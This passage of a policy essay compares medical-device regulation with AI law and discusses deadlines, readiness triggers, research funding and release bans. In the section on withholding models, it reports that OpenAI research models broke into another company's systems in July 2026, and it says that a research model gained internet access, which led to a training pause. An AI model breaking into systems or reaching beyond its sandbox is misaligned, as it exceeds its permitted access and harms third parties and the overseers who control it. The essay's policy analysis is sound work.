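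Without new certificates, manufacturers would have had to stop selling thousands of devices that hospitals relied on. The EU therefore extended the deadline in 2023. Higher-risk devices such as pacemakers were given until the end of 2027, according to the British government notice *Impact of extension of Medical Device Regulations transitional period*, and others until the end of 2028. A device qualified only if it was safe and its manufacturer had started moving to the new rules. The condition resembles the good-faith test that American carmakers had to pass for their extra year.

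Here the shortage was of assessors, not science, but manufacturers also caused some of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that manufacturers account for 58% of the time an application takes, and that the most common reason for refusal is an incomplete application.

More notified bodies have since qualified. The Austrian public health institute GÖG (2026) surveyed 53 bodies designated under the MDR or its sister regulation on laboratory tests. But the backlog has persisted. By the end of 2025, Team-NB's members had issued 17,260 certificates under the two regulations together, while applications under the MDR alone had reached 25,978, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR*.

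### Late evidence and changing products

Some diseases are so rare that a company could never recruit enough patients for a convincing trial. If a condition affects no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States, the company can apply for a humanitarian device exemption. It must still show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk, but it does not have to prove that the device is effective. A hospital ethics committee normally has to approve the device's use, and the law limits the company's profit. These exemptions are rare. AdvaMed counted one in fiscal 2022.

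For other devices, the FDA can require further studies as a condition of approval, or order them later, as it did for duodenoscopes. It also examined whether companies could collect more of their evidence after sale instead of before. By the end of 2014, it had reviewed 69% of the relevant device categories and proposed no change for most of them, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces Progress Regarding Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for PMAs* (2015). Brennan reported in *FDA Looks to Fine-Tune the Balance* (2016) that the FDA had completed the review.

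AI-enabled devices raise a different problem, because a company can change one substantially by retraining it. Fully reviewing every new version would discourage improvements, but allowing unrestricted updates would make the original review meaningless. A predetermined change control plan avoids both problems. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, specifies how it will test them, and assesses their risks. The regulator reviews the plan together with the device.

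Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version detects at least 95% of the strokes in 1,000 confirmed cases and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The company could then supply that version to hospitals without another review. The plan would not cover using the software to detect tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

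Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve such plans in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed letting notified bodies agree on similar plans with manufacturers, as RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* interprets this as preparation for adaptive technologies. The Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Medical Device Network.

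The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports.

### Weak evidence and slow approval

Critics of early approval can point to metal-on-metal hip joints. Companies brought new designs to the American market by claiming equivalence to older ones, without clinical trials of their own. Small, apparently harmless differences between designs added up to a product that nobody had properly tested. The manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR hip worldwide in August 2010 after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The FDA first required premarket approval for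 joints of this type six years later.

Requiring strict proof can also harm patients by delaying treatment. Replacement heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel went on sale in Europe in 2007 and in the United States in November 2011. In the American trial, which enrolled people too ill for surgery, 31% of those who received the valve died within a year, compared with 51% of those who received standard care. Some Americans who died while waiting would probably have lived longer with the valve. But the trial that delayed approval also showed how well the valve worked and how often it caused strokes.

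The evidence from Europe is harder to interpret. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules. That figure does not show how many of the withdrawn products were useful or had good substitutes. Crowell's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* reports that an official evaluation found the rules had improved safety but imposed high and often disproportionate costs.

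Both criticisms are justified, and how much each matters depends on what other treatments patients have. Waiting for better evidence on a new hip joint does little harm when surgeons already have reliable ones. A four-year wait can be fatal for a patient who cannot survive surgery and has no other treatment.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Premarket proof depends on a stated intended use, which determines whom the manufacturer tests the device on, what counts as a benefit and which risks matter. A general-purpose model may write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Nobody can list all its uses, let alone weigh the benefits and risks of each. If the law required reasonable assurance that such a model is "safe", the developer and the regulator would have no agreed test for it.

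When a language model has no intended use, a legislator can still require proof of safety for products built on it. Hiring software, for example, has an intended use, and its provider can measure accuracy and bias for that use. That evidence no longer applies if the model's developer replaces the model with a new version, so the provider would need a fixed version or enough notice to repeat its tests.

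The legislator could also require proof about one named danger. For example, a developer might have to show before release that its model gives people with basic training no significant help in making a biological weapon. Trials like Anthropic's, in which people planned with or without a model's help, would serve as the clinical trials. Such tests are inconclusive for models near the danger level, so a premarket rule would keep some models off the market that might be harmless. That may be acceptable for biological weapons, where a wrong approval could kill many people, but it would be harder to justify for a danger that the developer could correct after release.

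Judging a product's safety by its equivalence to an earlier one transfers poorly to AI models. Developers release new models to do more than the old ones could, so a model's safety record is weak evidence about its successor's new abilities. The comparison works better for safeguards. For example, Anthropic has promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version.

Change control plans have a similar limit. Article 43 of the AI Act already lets the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning make changes it specified in its original assessment. A hiring firm can say in advance that it will retrain its software on new job titles and how accurate the software must remain, but the developer of a frontier model cannot describe as completely what the model will be able to do after further training.

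Evidence gathered after release works best for frequent harms. About 850 samples were enough to show that one duodenoscope in fifteen was contaminated. A similar number of tests could reveal an equally common fault in a chatbot, but not a one-in-a-million failure. Evidence found after release also helps only if someone can act on it. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs the model itself, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

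Rules that depend on outside assessors also need enough assessors in place before the rules take effect. If AI auditors took as long to qualify as Europe's notified bodies did, an organisation that wanted to start auditing in January 2030 would have to apply by September 2027.

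## Choosing a legal rule for each class of duty

A legislator who knows whether a duty is achievable still has to decide what the law should do about it. Suppose one duty requires developers to show that a chatbot will never recommend a bad restaurant, and another requires them to show that a frontier model will never help anyone build a weapon. Nobody can show either, so both duties are likely infeasible as worded. A legislator can safely drop the restaurant duty, but may want to keep a frontier model off the market until its developer can provide more evidence about the weapons risk.

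### Class, severity, then rule

The legislator therefore chooses a rule by considering first the duty's class and then the severity of the harm that the duty should prevent. Severity depends on how many people the harm could affect and whether anyone could repair it.

| Class of duty | Limited or correctable harm | Grave or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable now | Fixed deadline | Fixed deadline, with an outside check before release |
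| Achievable now, but standards or assessors are missing | Readiness trigger with a latest start date | Fixed deadline, with the authority assessing products itself until others qualify |
| Achievable with research | State-of-the-art clause and disclosure of the gap | Deadline with a waiver and interim limits, or a ban until safety is shown if the harm could come first |
| Likely infeasible as worded | Narrower duty and disclosure of the gap | Ban until the developer shows safety from the named danger |

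Governments can fund research alongside any rule in the last two rows.

The duty to ensure that recruiters oversee hiring software effectively is achievable with research, and an employer can correct many errors once it finds them. A legislator could therefore require the best accepted oversight methods and make employers publish the share of planted errors that their recruiters catch. Protecting model weights against routine state operations is also achievable with research, but nobody can recall a stolen model, so best efforts and an honest report would not be enough for the most dangerous models.

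### Deadlines, waivers and readiness triggers

A fixed deadline suits a duty that companies already know how to meet, such as attaching a mark to generated images. Companies can plan for it, and nobody has to decide later when the duty should take effect. But if the legislator underestimates how long preparation takes, the regulator must either punish companies for something they could not avoid or ignore the breach. If the legislator postpones the deadline instead, companies learn to expect further postponements.

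A waiver keeps the deadline but allows for the possibility that it was set too early, so it fits a duty whose technology works in experiments but may not be ready on time. Suppose a law required audio watermarks to survive a fixed list of distortions by 2030. A provider that missed the date could get one more year if it had published its test results and met a lower interim standard. Carmakers similarly had to show good faith to get their extra year.

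A company that did little could get the same relief as one that invested heavily. Congress partly addressed this problem in 1977 by amending the Clean Air Act to let makers of heavy-duty engines sell some engines that exceed a new emissions limit if they pay a penalty. The EPA has to set the penalty high enough that these manufacturers gain no advantage over those that comply.

A readiness trigger starts a duty only once an authority confirms that the means of complying exist. It fits best when companies are waiting for something a public body can easily observe, such as a published standard or enough qualified auditors. It fits less well when the science is missing, because someone then has to judge whether a new method is good enough.

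A trigger can also delay a duty indefinitely, because the duty never starts if the authority never confirms readiness. American makers of some high-risk medical devices waited decades for a comparable decision. Companies whose experts help write the standards would also have a reason to write them slowly. Setting a latest start date for the duty limits both problems.

### The EU's choice between a trigger and fixed dates

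The EU faced this choice for its high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a readiness trigger, under which the duties would start after it had confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Providers of systems for listed purposes such as hiring would then have six months to comply, and those of systems in regulated products twelve. Without a confirmation, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

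Businesses disagreed about what should trigger the obligations. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start date linked to standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications associations wanted the obligations to start a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates. Large companies can probably interpret an unclear law with their own lawyers and engineers, while small firms depend more on a finished standard.

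The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, both chose fixed dates. Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a shared concern that nobody would know when the rules would take effect. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

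Recital 2 of the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, attributes the postponement to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to recital 40, these delays also threatened to make the duties ineffective and much more expensive to implement, so the original date was no longer justified.

The fixed dates match the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so the trigger could only have started the duties earlier. For hiring software, that would have required the Commission to confirm readiness before 2 June 2027. It could have done so by counting its own guidelines as adequate measures, but by October 2026 it had listed only one harmonised standard. Legislators reasonably gave up an uncertain chance of earlier protection for a date that companies could plan around.

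Postponing all the duties together is harder to defend. Both recitals describe missing institutions, whose absence affects some duties much more than others. A provider can keep logs and write instructions for use without a harmonised standard, but it needs one to know what level of robustness is enough. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities accepted that some reasons for the delay were at least partly objective. But they feared the delay's effect on fundamental rights and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as those on transparency. They also questioned whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

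One argument for a common date is that technical documentation has to show that a system meets all the other requirements, so a company that wrote it in 2026 would have to revise it once the standards arrived. That argument does not apply to logs. If providers of hiring software had started keeping logs in August 2026, auditors would have had more than a year of records by December 2027.

Other critics opposed the postponement as a whole, including, according to Niestadt, the consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by contrast, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time. She is right that a later date will not help if a duty is infeasible as worded. But most of the Act's high-risk duties are achievable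 or carry qualifiers, so the postponement can help if the EU uses the time to finish the standards.

The Commission published no impact assessment, saying it had no policy options that could "meaningfully be tested and compared". Parliament and the Council then replaced its option with another. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. That estimate does not include the harm to people whom faulty systems reject or misjudge in the meantime.

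Fixed dates also don't solve the original problem if the standards are late again. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have supporting measures ready in time, but the start dates do not depend on whether it does. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring products after sale, three months before the first duties apply. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Denmark supported definitive deadlines but criticised the postponement of guidance. Another delay would be disruptive, as the first was. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have applied, so until then companies had to prepare for a deadline they expected to be postponed.

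A fixed date can also encourage companies to sell early. Under recital 39, if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. A provider that discovers bias in an exempt product may hesitate to redesign it, because doing so would make the whole law apply.

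### Duties that still need research

A state-of-the-art clause suits a duty for which partial methods exist and are improving. It gives little protection when the best methods are weak, but a legislator can also require a minimum result, as the EU did for safeguards against AI-generated intimate images.

The clause can also discourage invention. A company that develops a better safeguard and publishes it may raise the legal standard for itself as well as its competitors, though it has less reason to object if it can sell the safeguard. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version of the clause. According to Williams and Freund, the company promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard works better and the cost is comparable.

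When a duty is infeasible as worded, the legislator can narrow it. The 2026 amendment did this with staff training. The original Act required companies to ensure that employees who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, which replaces an outcome duty with a process duty. Compliance is easier to prove, but a company can comply by running a course that teaches its staff very little.

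A disclosure rule requires a provider to tell buyers which risks a narrower duty leaves out because the provider cannot measure or control them. Buyers then decide whether to accept those risks. This works if the person reading the disclosure has a choice. An employer can reject hiring software with an untested weakness, but an applicant usually cannot choose which software an employer uses. Some disclosures would also help attackers, so providers may need to give the details to an authority in confidence.

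The remaining option is to pay for the missing science, as governments did for nuclear arms control. American, British and Soviet negotiators began discussing a test ban in 1958, but they could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1960 the United States expanded Vela Uniform, a research programme on this problem. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hardest to verify. By 1996, when states adopted a treaty banning all tests, seismologists had the methods to monitor it.

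The negotiators had in effect sorted the duties, imposed those they could check and funded research on the rest. This approach can be slow. Here, 36 years passed between the expansion of the programme and the full ban, and the 1996 treaty has still not entered into force. The ban required both scientific progress and governments that wanted it.

An AI law could make a duty depend on research milestones. Suppose a government paid for the development of a chip that securely counts its operations. If a prototype withstood six months of attack by outside experts before the end of 2029, a duty to install the counters would begin four years later. If it failed, the legislature would have to vote on whether to continue or to choose another rule. Without such a vote, researchers can keep publishing papers without any duty taking effect.

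### What public research programmes spend

Public spending on the science behind these duties has been modest. The main programmes that governments launched between 2023 and 2025 had the following initial budgets:

| Programme | Initial budget | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave |
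| The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute | £15 million, partly from companies and charities | Keeping advanced AI under human control |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from the US National Science Foundation | $20 million, half of it from philanthropists | Safety of systems that learn from data |
| A tender by the EU's AI Office | €9.08 million | Tests of general-purpose models for systemic risks |

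Most of these budgets cover several years. The list leaves out the running costs of government institutes and the developers' own research, so it understates total spending, but it does give a sense of priorities. Even the lowest estimate of businesses' savings from the EU's postponement is more than seven times the value of the AI Office's tender.

The programmes concentrate on guarantees, alignment and evaluation, but a legislator who wants enforceable duties also needs both audio watermarks that survive re-recording and field trials of human oversight. These problems are narrower and their results can be measured, so they would suit milestones well.

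### Banning a model until its developer shows that it is safe

The strictest rule prohibits release until the developer proves that a model does not pose a named danger. It fits grave harms that nobody could undo after release. It also raises the central dispute about sorting duties by feasibility.

Under an old legal principle, the law should not demand the impossible. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed rules that do so among the ways lawmakers can fail to make law at all. People cannot use such a rule to guide their behaviour. Because no one can comply, an authority that cannot punish everyone has to choose whom to punish. Companies may also lose respect for the duties they could have met.

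The opposing argument is that a developer can always decline to release its model, so everyone can obey a duty to "show that it is safe or do not release it", even if nobody knows how to show safety. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of power stations in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976). An electricity company argued that it could not meet Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide. The court held that the EPA could not reject a state's plan on that ground, because Congress had meant polluting plants to comply or close. The company could still ask the state for an exemption.

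Each side is right about a differently worded duty. A law that orders developers to prevent all misuse, but lets them sell models in the meantime, demands the impossible. Fuller's objection doesn't apply if the law instead makes release conditional on proof, because developers can comply by not releasing the model. But if no developer can supply the proof, the condition amounts to a ban. Legislators should then debate it as a ban, including the medical, scientific and commercial benefits that people would lose, and not present it as a technical requirement that companies will soon meet.

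Withholding a model from release also has limits. It does nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a product can harm people who depend on it. A model can also cause damage before release, as OpenAI's research models did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems. To prevent such harm, the developer would have to secure the training process or not train the model.

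### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied a ban of this kind on Anthropic, because the company promised to pause if it could not keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe than if that company had continued, because the level of catastrophic risk depends on all frontier developers. If Anthropic alone stopped, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

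The old promise always had exceptions. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under both versions, Anthropic started from strict protections and could relax them if others did less, whereas under version 3.0 it starts from weaker protections and adds stronger ones if others adopt them too or if it has a clear lead.

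Anthropic also said the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or a pause. Any law that lets developers decide when a stricter duty begins would have the same problem.

Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option. They value the new risk reports because Anthropic can use them to state publicly that the industry's overall risk is unacceptable, even if the company itself doesn't pause.

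They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible warning that could have prompted governments and competitors to act, and they do not expect a worrying report to do the same. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models.

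This argument depends heavily on whether Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Every developer can claim to be more careful, so a regulator cannot accept that claim as an excuse from any of them. The argument is stronger as a case for legislation, because pausing is achievable now and the obstacle is competition, which a rule binding every competitor would reduce. Williams and Freund therefore say that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. A national law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue, so the same problem would arise between governments.

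### What stopping cost in 2026

Pauses later that year give some evidence of how much stopping sets a developer back. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the second pause in its November account of how it manages risk, and it still released a new flagship model in mid-November.

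Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

A leading developer can evidently stop for some weeks without its competitors' agreement. This weakens any claim that competition makes every pause impossible, including the broadest reading of Anthropic's argument in February. It is much weaker evidence about whether a long pause is possible, because the companies chose when to stop and for how long, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and customers could keep using existing models.

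The benefits may have been small too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate is modeled rather than measured, but it suggests that a pause that imposes little burden may also delay those capabilities only slightly. Anthropic's halt on general releases is closer to a ban until safety is shown, because it has no end date. The halt is too recent for us to know how large a burden such a ban would impose.

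### Who judges feasibility

Sorting duties by feasibility could give industry a veto. Developers know the most about their own systems, and they would have a strong incentive to call a duty impossible if that were enough to remove it.

Making the rule depend on severity as well as class removes part of that incentive. If a developer persuades an authority that nobody can show a model is safe from helping with biological weapons, the result is a ban rather than an exemption. Developers will therefore tend to exaggerate what they can prove about grave harms, and the authority has to examine their safety cases sceptically. For limited harms, developers still gain by claiming that they can do little, so the legislator should expect both overstatement and understatement.

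The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose that waiting a year for better evidence would remove a risk of catastrophe but cost the public €5 billion in lost benefits, and that the catastrophe would cause €5 trillion in harm. Release is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below

€5 billion / €5 trillion = 0.1%

If credible estimates range from 0.001% to 5%, the calculation does not settle whether the model should be released. The model goes on sale if the authority has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. For grave and irreversible harms, the developer should bear the burden of proof, since it controls the evidence and a mistaken release could not be undone. For limited harms, an authority can allow release and require the developer to fix what goes wrong.

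A company that claims a duty is infeasible should have to prove it with test results and a record of what it tried. If one competitor has met the duty, that should normally defeat the claim. For example, a developer whose safeguards fail much sooner than a rival's could not plausibly say that nobody can do better.

The claimant can also reduce some obstacles itself. Anthropic lacks established organisations to review its risk reports, but Williams and Freund point out that it could encourage such organisations by committing to work with them. An authority could accept for one year that broader outside review is infeasible, on condition that the company makes this commitment.

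Whoever judges whether a duty is feasible should have no stake in the answer. Under the EU's proposed trigger, the Commission would have decided whether supporting measures, including its own guidelines, were adequate. Standards committees rely on experts from the companies that will have to comply. Niestadt cites Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel, who criticises the drafting of guidelines under the AI Act as slow and favourable to established companies. The National Academy of Sciences' role in the American emissions law is a better model. The AI Act's existing scientific panel of independent experts could assess feasibility in the same way.

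Independent judges also need staff who can repeat a developer's tests. The Commission estimated that its AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for the new tasks in its 2025 proposal, and that it could fill only 15 of them by moving existing staff. An authority without such staff will rely on the companies' own account of what is possible, whoever formally bears the burden of proof.

Each finding of infeasibility should also expire, for example after a year, unless the company proves it again. Companies would then have to keep looking for a solution, and the authority could check at each renewal whether anyone had found one.
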